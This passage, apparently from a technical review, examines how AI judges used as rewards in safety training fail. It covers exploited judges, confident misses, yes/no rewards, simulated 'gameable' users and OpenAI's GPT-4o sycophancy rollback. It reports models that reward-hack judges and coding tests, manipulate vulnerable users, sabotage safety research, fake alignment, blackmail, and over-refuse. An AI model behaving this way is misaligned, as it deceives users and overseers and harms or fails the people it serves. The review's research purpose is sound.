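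One result appears to contradict Wang's. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges, a model and a version of it that its developers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the trained model's ordinary answers (97.9 per cent against 93.3), but on hard problems the trained model exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original judge in only one. Fine-tuning had also made the judge much more willing to accept certain rare answers.

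The results are compatible if accuracy is a good guide only when it is measured on the kinds of answers that training will reward. Wang's models made ordinary arithmetic mistakes from the start, so the AUC already included the errors that mattered. The weaknesses Lyu and colleagues studied were too rare to affect the accuracy figure. Wang also limits the AUC finding to general models used as judges without further training.

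Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the model exploited the judge on the hard set and not on the easy one, and the reverse never happened. GRPO's arithmetic helps to explain why. If the judge accepts a share q of eight answers, each accepted answer receives an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

An accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5 when it is the only one of eight accepted, and about 0.5 when six are accepted. So an undeserved reward changes the model much more on a problem it usually fails than on one it usually solves.

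### What carries over to safety training

Most of these tasks concern medical completeness, arithmetic or access decisions, and their results can't be applied directly to harmful requests. The safety studies described earlier changed more than one thing at a time. In *RUBAS*, for example, the rubric reward also covered tool use, which the Qwen3Guard reward did not, so the rubric reward's better results could come from the broader standard instead of the better judge.

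To fully separate the effect of judge quality from the effect of using the same judge for training and evaluation, an experiment would train a model with each of several judges and have every judge score every resulting model. All the other judges would score a model highly if its training judge was good, whereas a high score from the training judge alone would suggest that the model benefited from the match. *SHALLOWDEFEND* and Plaut's study each tested only some of these combinations. Wang's re-scoring applied different judges to selected wrong solutions, but not to whole models.

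The finding about over-generous judges can apply even to a strict guard classifier in safety training. Such a classifier seldom passes a dangerous answer, but if it gives full marks to every refusal, it is over-generous to unnecessary ones. Most chat models already have a habit of refusing, so both factors in exposure are high. This fits the earlier experiment that used Qwen3Guard's verdict as the only reward, after which the model refused almost everything. A developer therefore has to ask which of the model's existing habits the judge scores too highly, even when the judge is strict about danger.

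The result on hard problems may also apply to safety prompts, though none of these studies tested that. If the medicine assistant answers a difficult request safely only once in eight attempts and the judge wrongly passes one unsafe answer, the mistake could double the number of rewarded answers in that group and give the unsafe answer the same large advantage as the safe one. If the assistant already answers a request safely seven times out of eight, the same mistake would make all eight rewards equal and would give GRPO no training signal.

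## Checking a safety judge before and while it serves as the reward

Training can turn up judge errors that are rare in ordinary answers, so a developer has to check a safety judge on labelled answers before training and again on the answers that training produces. In the four stages that Lee and colleagues propose, the developer sets a confidence threshold on labelled data, looks for errors on more labelled data, uses reference judges to measure missed harm during training, and has people audit a sample. They tried all four stages on a commercial judge called Jev.

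### Jev and its confidence threshold

Jev is a decision model, meaning it gives a probability for each permitted answer to a question and writes no text. Its maker, TypeSafe, opened early access on 15 September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of the first 28 papers on such models, found that Jev's architecture, training data and training reward are not public. Outsiders can learn about its errors only by testing it, but that is cheap. Judge calls cost about two dollars for each run that used Jev's probability as the reward.

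Lee and colleagues asked Jev whether an answer meaningfully helps cause harm. If p is the probability it gives to "true", its confidence is

c = max(p, 1 − p).

A p of 0.02 means that Jev is 98 per cent confident the answer is safe, while a p of 0.6 means that it is only 60 per cent confident the answer is harmful. Developers can accept verdicts whose confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a stronger, more expensive judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this approach on general tasks. A threshold of 0.9 would have accepted 3,744 of Jev's verdicts and sent 1,106 to the stronger judge. On one benchmark, Jev's confident verdicts were wrong 2.1 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for GPT-6. On another, they were wrong 6.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent for GPT-6.

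A harmful answer that Jev confidently passes as safe is a "confident miss". The gate never sends it to the stronger judge. It also gets almost the full reward in training, because the reward on harmful prompts is 1 − p.

Lee and colleagues set the threshold using 100 human-labelled responses from WildGuardTest, a public dataset. They chose 0.93, the lowest threshold at which at least 95 per cent of the confident verdicts were correct. They also fixed the wording of the question before training and defined the answers "true" and "false" to match their names. Other researchers had found that decision models may follow an answer's name even when it conflicts with the definition, much as Alloula and colleagues found with the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

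Lee and colleagues fixed only the threshold rule in advance. They based the pass and fail rules for the later stages on the study's own results, so those results can't show how well the rules would work for another judge.

### Errors that several judges share

Jev then scored the other 1,609 answers in WildGuardTest, 267 of which people had labelled harmful. It confidently passed 30 of the harmful answers (11.2 per cent) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. All its confident errors were therefore too lenient, which was the more damaging kind of error in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments. A threshold of 0.99 would have cut the confident misses to 1.9 per cent of the harmful answers, but the stronger judge would then have had to read 63 per cent of all answers instead of 19 per cent.

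A second judge that takes little compute could catch some of the harmful answers that the first one misses. Lee and colleagues ran two guard classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on the same answers, with thresholds that would also send 19 per cent of them to a stronger judge. Llama Guard confidently missed 29 harmful answers and WildGuard 33. Of the 30 that Jev had confidently missed, Llama Guard missed 15 and WildGuard 16. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard would have missed only about three of the 30. Adding either classifier would still have helped, since it would have flagged about half of Jev's confident misses or sent them to the stronger judge, but it would have helped far less than the classifiers' separate error rates suggest.

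The overlap was even larger outside safety. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave Jev and three inexpensive language models the same criteria for judging essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and other texts. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0 per cent of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50.3 per cent expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also made the same errors.

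Noisy human labels could explain part of this overlap, as they could in Gehrmann's comparison of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge this possibility. Noisy labels could also explain some of Jev's 30 confident misses, since Lee and colleagues did not relabel them.

### The share and the amount of missed harm

WildGuardTest contains a fixed set of answers, so it can't show whether training will make Jev's confident misses more common. Lee and colleagues tracked this with two measures, using reference judges to decide which answers were harmful:

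share = confident misses / all harmful answers

amount = confident misses / all answers to harmful prompts

Both measures cover only harmful prompts. Suppose the medicine assistant writes 1,000 answers to such prompts early in training. A reference judge finds 100 of them harmful, and the training judge confidently passed 15 of those. The share is 15 per cent of the harmful answers, and the amount is 1.5 per cent of all 1,000. Later, only 30 answers in 1,000 are harmful, and the training judge confidently passed 6 of them. The share rises to 20 per cent, but the amount falls to 0.6 per cent.

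Training has made both kinds of harmful answer rarer, but the kind the judge recognises has fallen faster. Lee and colleagues call this concentration. If the confident misses had instead risen from 15 to 25 while the total fell from 100 to 30, the assistant would be giving more of the harmful answers that the judge rewards. They call this escape. The number of confident misses distinguishes the two cases, whereas their share of all harmful answers rises in both.

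The primary reference judge was Qwen3Guard, which scored every answer in each run. The second was gpt-oss-120b, a large open OpenAI model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as a training judge. Lee and colleagues compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299. A reward passes if the 95 per cent interval for the change in the amount is entirely below zero, and fails if it is entirely above. If the interval includes zero, or if the second reference judge finds a significant rise, people have to audit the answers.

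### Results with different rewards

Jev's probability supplied the safety reward in 11 runs, seven with Llama-3.1-8B and four with Qwen2.5-7B. The amount of missed harm fell in all 11 according to Qwen3Guard, and in 10 according to gpt-oss. Seven runs passed outright because their falls were statistically reliable. The other four needed a human audit, but only two received one. In one of the two main Llama runs, the amount fell from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent while the share rose from 14.3 to 18.1 per cent, much as in the invented example.

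Lee and colleagues then reduced the same judge to a yes/no reward on Llama. An answer to a harmful prompt earned 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This reward failed. The share of harmful output, as measured by Qwen3Guard, rose from 2.4 to 3.9 per cent in one run and from 2.0 to 3.7 per cent in the other. But the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 28.7 per cent to about 16.5, so a developer who checked only HarmBench would have seen a clear improvement. The harm score on StrongREJECT rose only slightly, from 1.8 to 2.1 and 2.2 out of 100.

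The yes/no form may not have this effect everywhere. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the yes/no verdicts, the amount rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was statistically reliable. Nobody trained the Qwen model on Jev's yes/no verdicts. The rise on Llama with Jev's verdicts was reliable only for medical and mental-health prompts, where it reached 5.2 and 6.7 points. The researchers split the prompts by subject after seeing the results, and gpt-oss's grading showed no reliable change on the health prompts. The effect is therefore not established, but it gives a developer of a medical assistant a reason to run the test.

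The two reference judges disagreed when WildGuard's probability was the reward. Missed harm as measured by Qwen3Guard stayed near 0.2 per cent, and harmful answers of any kind almost disappeared by the same measure, falling from 8.8 to 0.4 per cent in the first run. Missed harm as measured by gpt-oss rose from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent in the first run, a reliable increase, and from 1.18 to 1.54 per cent in the second, which was not reliable. StrongREJECT supports gpt-oss's result, since it gave the trained model a higher harm score than the original model in both runs. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are both guard classifiers and may overlook the same answers.

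The next table gives Llama's benchmark results after 300 steps, with two runs for each reward. The first, third and fourth columns are percentages, and StrongREJECT is scored from 0 to 100. OR-Bench-Hard measures over-refusal on 1,319 requests. For the last column, gpt-oss compared each model's answers to ordinary instructions with the original model's.

| Source of the safety reward | HarmBench attack success | StrongREJECT | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | Preferred to original |
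|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7 | 1.8 | 28.7 | – |
| Jev, probability | 4.0, 15.3 | 0.9, 1.3 | 25.6, 15.7 | 22.7, 34.1 |
| The same, plus helpfulness | 1.7, 3.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 42.8, 22.9 | 59.4, 53.2 |
| Jev, yes/no | 16.3, 16.7 | 2.1, 2.2 | 9.0, 24.0 | 27.5, 33.9 |
| Jev, with GPT-4o-mini when unsure | 2.3, 9.7 | 0.6, 1.5 | 49.7, 39.3 | 17.0, 26.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, yes/no | 6.0, 7.7 | 2.9, 2.7 | 29.7, 31.5 | 25.3, 33.1 |
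| WildGuard, probability | 4.0, 6.3 | 4.6, 3.1 | 59.1, 19.6 | 40.3, 45.2 |

Training on Jev's probability made the Llama model safer but much less helpful. The "plus helpfulness" reward restores most of the lost helpfulness by also using Jev to score how well the model fulfils harmless requests. The model trained with this reward wrote shorter answers than the original model, so it did not win the comparison by writing more. On Qwen, the same addition raised the preference rate from below 20 per cent to about 45 per cent, still short of parity. Over-refusal was also worse on Qwen. The original Qwen model refused 17.9 per cent of the OR-Bench-Hard requests, while the models trained on Jev's probability refused 47.8 and 76.9 per cent.

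Sending Jev's uncertain cases to GPT-4o-mini brought no clear safety gain on Llama and raised over-refusal. The human audit may explain why. Among the answers Jev was unsure about, GPT-4o-mini caught seven of the nine that people had labelled harmful, but it also flagged 58 per cent of the harmless ones.

Small differences in the table mean little. In the second run with Jev's probability, HarmBench attack success was 3.3 per cent after 100 steps, 1.3 after 200 and 15.3 after 300, so which saved copy the developer chooses could matter more than which reward. Both models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and training changed only a small set of added weights. Including the helpfulness term in the probability reward made a large difference on the preference measure in all four pairs of runs, but the ranking of the other rewards could easily change with more runs.

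### Why yes/no rewards often carry no signal

Yes/no rewards often give all eight answers in a GRPO group the same reward, which leaves no training signal. On Llama, 92 per cent of the groups for harmful prompts had no signal under Jev's yes/no reward, compared with 70 to 75 per cent when its probability was the reward. On Qwen, 40 per cent of groups had no signal under the probability reward, compared with about 85 per cent under GPT-4o-mini's yes/no verdicts. Tang and Zheng note that probabilities can also tie, because Jev outputs them in steps of 0.01. For example, eight plain refusals might all score 0.01.

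Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the formula for yes/no rewards. If each answer to a prompt is safe with probability s, a group of G answers contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

1 − s^G − (1 − s)^G.

A group of eight answers has a 99 per cent chance of being mixed when s is 0.5, 34 per cent when s is 0.95, and 8 per cent when s is 0.99 or 0.01. If every harmful prompt had s = 0.85, which is close to the overall safety rate in Lee and colleagues' yes/no runs, 73 per cent of groups would be mixed. Only 8 per cent were, so the model must have answered most prompts either almost always safely or almost always unsafely.

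These two situations call for different responses from the developer, because the model has little left to learn on a prompt where all eight answers are safe but badly needs correction on one where all eight are unsafe. When Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with yes/no rewards, about half of the groups were entirely unsafe. In the Llama runs, most answers were safe, so most of the groups without a signal were probably entirely safe too, and the figure of 92 per cent is less worrying than it sounds.

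Entirely unsafe groups can also make a common training option counterproductive. Some developers add an entropy bonus, which rewards variety, alongside the usual KL penalty. When the safety reward gives no direction, these two terms are all that is left. Chen and colleagues prove that the model then moves towards probabilities proportional to

(starting probability)^α, with α = k / (k + h),

where k and h are the weights of the penalty and the bonus. With equal weights, α is one half. Two unsafe answers with starting probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent would move to 67 and 33 per cent, so the model's answers would become more varied but no safer.

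Their remedy supplies a safe example answer for each harmful prompt and trains the model to make that answer more likely, even when all eight of its own answers were unsafe. They also make three other changes, including discarding the answers that differ least in reward. For Qwen3-8B, they averaged the harmful-answer rates on three benchmarks and the over-refusal rate on a fourth. The average was 19.6 per cent before training, 15.5 after plain GRPO and 1.9 after the full method. The method without the example answers reached 4.7 per cent, so the other changes account for most of the improvement. Three existing methods, designed for the same problem outside safety or for related problems, scored between 16.1 and 16.5 per cent, no better than plain GRPO.

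Lee and colleagues suggest a second drawback of yes/no rewards, which is that the few groups with a signal receive an oversized one. In those groups, the standard deviation of the rewards was about 0.41, compared with 0.06 under the probability reward. But their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which should remove this difference. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the squared advantages in a group add up to

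Gσ² / (σ + ε)²,

where σ is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The sum is almost exactly G whether σ is 0.06 or 0.41. A group with a signal therefore pushes the model about equally hard under either reward.

The same division can be a disadvantage when the reward is a probability. If Jev gives seven refusals a p of 0.01 and the eighth a p of 0.02, GRPO discourages the eighth almost as strongly as it would discourage one dangerous answer among seven safe ones. Whether this helps depends on whether such small differences are meaningful. The probability reward probably helps because it gives GRPO more groups to learn from and ranks the answers within them more finely. A reward with three or five levels might provide much of the same benefit, but Lee and colleagues did not try one.

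He and colleagues also propose monitoring the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. This takes no extra computation because GRPO already calculates the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In their work on mathematics, 28 to 45 per cent of training batches gave no signal. Across 245 training configurations, this share, measured early in training, explained 62 per cent of the variation in final accuracy. For safety training, a developer would need to count entirely safe and entirely unsafe groups separately, because only a rise in entirely unsafe groups is a bad sign.

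### What the human audit found

All the counts of missed harm so far rely on the reference judges' verdicts. To check those verdicts, two annotators labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability. Jev had confidently passed 60 of these answers although Qwen3Guard had labelled them unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only 8 of the 60, or 13.3 per cent (95 per cent interval 5.0 to 23.3). Qwen3Guard had labelled 18 of the 60 "unsafe", the label the two measures use, and the final human label was "harmful" for only 2 of those.

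The reference judge therefore overstated the confident misses seven- to ninefold. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a separate audit with human labels, also found that automated safety judges overstate harm. If the same correction applied to the yes/no runs, the rise of 1.5 to 1.7 points in missed harm would shrink to about 0.2 points, or two answers in a thousand. Nobody audited those runs, so the true factor is unknown. A constant overstatement would not change the direction of a trend, but the audit of the reference judge covered only the end of training, so it can't show whether the overstatement was constant.

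Qwen3Guard also missed some harm. The annotators' final labels were "harmful" for two answers that both Qwen3Guard and Jev had called safe. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 per cent of the answers both judges call safe are harmful. Late in training in these runs, the Qwen3Guard estimate of harm that Jev missed was about 1 per cent, or roughly 0.1 per cent after a ninefold correction. Harmful answers that both judges miss might therefore be as common as those Qwen3Guard correctly identifies, although each estimate is based on only two answers.

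The annotators often disagreed (Cohen's κ = 0.21), and when they did, the final label followed one designated annotator. If an answer counted as harmful whenever at least one annotator called it harmful, 20 of the 60 disputed answers would count, and the overstatement would be threefold.

These disagreements weaken the study's most striking evidence that even the best judges overlook what Jev overlooks. Jev had confidently passed ten answers whose final human label was "harmful". GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only the same one. But none of the ten answers was labelled harmful by both annotators, so a judge that passed one of them may have made a defensible choice. The result gives a developer little reason to expect a stronger judge to settle such cases, but it is weak evidence that strong judges miss clear harm.

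Human and automated scores can agree much better over a whole test. Chen and colleagues had Llama Guard 3, GPT-6 and people evaluate their Qwen3-8B models. The average error was 15.5, 16.5 and 16.8 per cent respectively after plain GRPO, and 1.9, 2.1 and 1.9 per cent after their full method. Most answers in such a test are probably easy to classify, whereas Lee and colleagues deliberately chose many on which two judges disagreed. Automated judges may therefore be good enough to detect a large improvement but still be unreliable for counting the few harmful answers that remain.

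### Repeating the checks when the judge changes

TypeSafe replaced Jev 1.13.0 with 1.14.0 during the study. A company can change a hosted judge in ways that its customers can't inspect, so Lee and colleagues propose rules for which checks to repeat.

| Check | After a new version of the same judge | After a switch to another judge |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Keep it if confident verdicts are still at least 95 per cent correct | Choose a new one |
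| Errors on labelled answers | Score all of them again | Score all of them |
| Missed harm during training | Train with the new version and measure again | Train and measure |
| Human audit | Only if the training result is unclear | Always |

Scoring all 4,324 labelled answers again cost 14 cents. The two versions agreed on 98.2 to 99.3 per cent of verdicts, depending on the dataset. On WildGuardTest, the new version had 29 confident misses instead of 30 and still no confident false alarms. Some disagreement is normal even without an update. Tang and Zheng cite a test in which 4 of 510 labels (0.8 per cent) changed when researchers repeated an identical request to Jev.

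At the old threshold of 0.93, 97.3 per cent of confident verdicts were correct, which still met the 95 per cent rule. Choosing the lowest acceptable threshold again would have reduced it to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 calibration answers. That would have let more verdicts through unchecked even though the judge had hardly changed, so Lee and colleagues keep the old threshold unless it fails the rule.

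The training check is harder to interpret because the Llama runs used version 1.13.0 of the judge and the Qwen runs used 1.14.0. Missed harm fell with both versions, but only training the same model with each would show what the update changed. Each run took about six hours on one graphics processor, so a developer of small models could make this comparison after every update. For a large model, repeating the full training could be too expensive, and the developer might have to test the new judge on a smaller model, which may behave differently.

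The study's only example of switching to another judge was WildGuard. The same 95 per cent rule set WildGuard's threshold at 0.99, compared with 0.93 for Jev, so reusing Jev's threshold would have let through verdicts that did not meet the rule. The proposed rules also required a human audit for this switch, which Lee and colleagues did not carry out. It is therefore unclear whether the rise in missed harm measured by gpt-oss was real. The sevenfold overstatement is not evidence either way, because it came from Qwen3Guard's verdicts on models trained with Jev.

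## Rewarded behaviour that the safety evaluation does not test

Training may reward harm in situations that the safety evaluation never includes, so two judges can mislead a developer even if they agree on every answer they both read. Suppose the medicine assistant learns from its users' ratings. Most users give high ratings to accurate advice, but 2 per cent want approval for taking more than the safe dose and give high ratings when they get it. The assistant can learn to recognise these users and encourage them. A safety test that consists of requests for poisons will not detect this change, however accurate its judge.

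If a share q of the test prompts comes from such users, the assistant gives harmful answers to a share h of those prompts, and it answers everyone else safely, the test will measure a failure rate of

q × h.

In the poison test q is zero, so the result is zero whatever h is. A test that sampled ordinary conversations at random would have a q of 0.02. Even if the assistant encouraged 80 per cent of these users, the measured rate would be 1.6 per cent and would pass a release threshold of 2 per cent. A sample of 100 conversations would also have a 13 per cent chance of containing none of these users. To see the problem, the developer has to score these users' conversations separately, which requires knowing that such users exist.

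### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this failure with simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. Some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. In one environment the model acted as a therapy chatbot, and gameable users approved when it supported habits such as drug abuse. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage such habits in them while behaving properly with the rest.

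Williams and colleagues found that public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not detect the change. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding standard safety examples to the training data improved the scores, which would have led a developer relying on them to think the remedy had worked. But the harm to gameable users barely fell, even when those examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the data.

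Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a travel-booking environment the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking. The judge checked these conversations but missed the subtler manipulation, so better coverage alone would not have been enough.

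These experiments used few models, so they could not show which kinds of model are most at risk. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the environments and trained 11 open chat models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in each. Half of the users were gameable. In Therapy Talk, the model is a therapy chatbot whose prompt includes notes on each user's character. In Action Advice, it is a general assistant, and users ask whether to try something harmful for the first time. Gameable users want approval, which only their writing style reveals. In Political QA, gameable users want the model to agree with their politics, and the harm is uncritical agreement.

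Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied each user would be. Training used GRPO for 300 steps, with three runs for each model in each environment. GPT-4.1-mini scored how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 10. The main result for each model is its harm gap, the largest amount by which the harm score with gameable users exceeded the score with other users at any point in training. A developer might release a version of the model from a different point.

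The researchers checked the evaluation judge by rating 150 answers themselves, without seeing its scores or which model had written each answer. The judge's agreement with the average of two raters was 0.786 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the third rater's was 0.807. But the judge rated harm lower than the people did, giving Action Advice answers an average of 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with their 3.3. Its scores are therefore good enough to compare models but understate how harmful the advice was.

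The table gives rank correlations between the harm gap and what researchers could measure before this training. The last five rows are public safety benchmarks on which a higher score means a safer model, so a useful benchmark would have a strongly negative correlation.

| Known before training | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
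| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Sycophancy | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Discrim-Eval (discrimination) | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| BBQ (social bias) | +0.19 | −0.07 | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI (unethical play in text games) | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |

Larger models did less harm in Therapy Talk and more in the other two environments. The contrast with Action Advice is surprising, because both it and Therapy Talk involve a user who is considering something harmful. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore changed Action Advice step by step to make it more like Therapy Talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation between size and harm, but the correlation came close to the one in Therapy Talk only after they also added notes about the users' vulnerability and gave both kinds of user the same writing style.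 They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution but are also better at noticing and exploiting hints about what a user wants to hear. This fits the results, but each change built on the previous one, so the experiment can't show what matching the writing styles would do alone.

Testing the models before training would have done little to predict which became harmful. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began Therapy Talk with a harm gap of zero, but the 4-billion model later had a larger gap than the two smallest Qwen models. Earlier safety training did matter. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful in Therapy Talk as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size did little harm.

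### Why the benchmarks predicted so little

Five of the safety benchmarks in the table come from *Safetywashing*, in which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each model, using the weighted sum that best captured how the models differed. They correlated this score with results on safety benchmarks across 26 chat models. The correlation was 82.2 per cent for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81.2 per cent for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A company could raise either benchmark score by building a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

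More capable models tended to do worse on two other benchmarks. The correlation between capability and score was −49.9 per cent for MACHIAVELLI and −66.8 per cent for sycophancy. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than capability, not that the benchmark is good.

Eshuijs and colleagues chose benchmarks that had done fairly well in this analysis, and most still failed to predict the harm. Two that the table omits, on stereotypes and on calibration, had correlations between −0.15 and +0.44. A benchmark can avoid safetywashing and still miss the behaviour that a particular reward encourages. But with only 11 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 in size to be statistically reliable, so some of these benchmarks may have moderate predictive power that the study could not detect.

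Eshuijs and colleagues emphasise sycophancy as the exception. They suggest that sycophancy scores predict harm when the model has to infer what the user would like to hear, as in Action Advice. But capability predicted harm there slightly better (+0.90 against −0.87), and capable models tend to score badly on the sycophancy benchmark. In all three environments, the correlation for sycophancy has the opposite sign to that for capability, as one would expect if the sycophancy score were partly a proxy for capability. The result for Political QA is also fragile. When the researchers left out one model at a time, the correlation for sycophancy ranged from −0.03 to +0.44, which is hard to reconcile with the reported −0.57 for all 11 models.

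Models with better Discrim-Eval scores did less harm in Therapy Talk but more in Political QA, and both correlations were statistically reliable. Someone who had tested the benchmark only in Therapy Talk might have wrongly relied on it to predict harm in every environment.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a similar failure in a product that 500 million people were using each week. The company finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. As well as flattering users, the updated model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

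OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. It called this an early assessment and described no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

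The tests before release mostly looked good, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. Yet OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage sycophancy, and some of its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Because the rules covered the behaviour, matching the wording of the reward more closely to them would not have exposed the fault. The company needed to test the model in conversations where agreeing with the user was harmful.

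In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, but their approval was weak evidence that it had improved. OpenAI measures such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward. The same weakness affects any judge used for both training and evaluation. Expert testers provided more independent evidence, and some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway.

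OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a launch. That should help with obvious sycophancy, but the tests may miss subtler cases. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models seriously harmed a few users while scoring normally on existing sycophancy benchmarks. A better test would use the conversations that produced the ratings, particularly those in which users rewarded advice that a careful reader would consider bad. Only the developer can run this test, since outsiders don't have the conversations.

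### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

In the cases so far, the evaluation missed the same kind of behaviour that the reward encouraged, but training on one kind of task can also affect a model's behaviour on quite different ones, which makes it harder to decide what to test. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat on coding tasks of the kind the company uses in production. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that these models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

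Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that MacDiarmid and colleagues found a model that still misbehaved in some contexts after ordinary safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Eshuijs and colleagues report that more varied safety training was among the remedies that worked. According to Jose and Stastny, the most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat on the tasks, but it doesn't learn to misbehave elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that cheating with permission gives the model no reason to act like a system that breaks rules.

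Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to make the tests pass without solving the problem. The models that learned to cheat soon did so almost every time. The researchers then tested whether the models misbehaved in other situations, for example by blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system or inventing an offence by a colleague. The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined scale where higher is worse. With inoculation prompts, cheating models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Another replication they cite found no measurable benefit from these prompts, so whether they work may depend on the model or the set-up.

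They also tried to give the model the same permission in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents in which cheating on tests was a helpful way to find faults. Afterwards the model described such cheating favourably, defended that view in debates, and was more approving of examples of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had never seen them. The model's stated beliefs suggested that it had accepted the permission, so an evaluation of those beliefs would have predicted the opposite.

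Dubiński and colleagues show that a small change to a prompt can reveal misalignment that a test would otherwise miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary helpful answers and computer code with hidden security flaws. When 20 per cent of the examples were flawed code, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to general questions such as how to make money quickly. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. This time, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 per cent of the time. The questions and the standard for a misaligned answer were the same, so the difference came from the formatting instruction.

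Further safety training did not fully remove the behaviour. Models trained first on flawed code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code. Inoculation prompts had a similar weakness, since a sentence of the same form could trigger misbehaviour even if it meant the opposite. The effect was smaller when the model learned from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on artificial data, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in products.

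Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested a similar separation with reinforcement learning. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests only when these were written as mathematics problems, and penalised it for complying with the same requests in plain words. After 60 training steps, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 82 per cent of new requests in mathematical form, up from 8 per cent. The rate barely changed on the plain versions, which the StrongREJECT benchmark normally contains. The reward was sound on plain requests, so the scores of a judge that saw only those requests would have matched it.

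Training the model beforehand to follow a written set of principles delayed the change. Models trained this way gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of the mathematical requests after 60 steps, but by 120 steps they had almost caught up with models that lacked this training. When the researchers also rewarded the principles on some of the other prompts, the rate after 120 steps was 65 per cent. Applying the principles in part of the training slowed the change but did not stop it where the reward favoured breaking them.

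In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the same models in coding environments that they could cheat. The models learned to cheat on new coding tasks despite their principles, but they still cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on short written tasks that also invited cheating. A developer who tested them only on the written tasks could have concluded that they still followed their principles.

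### Tasks in which breaking a rule pays

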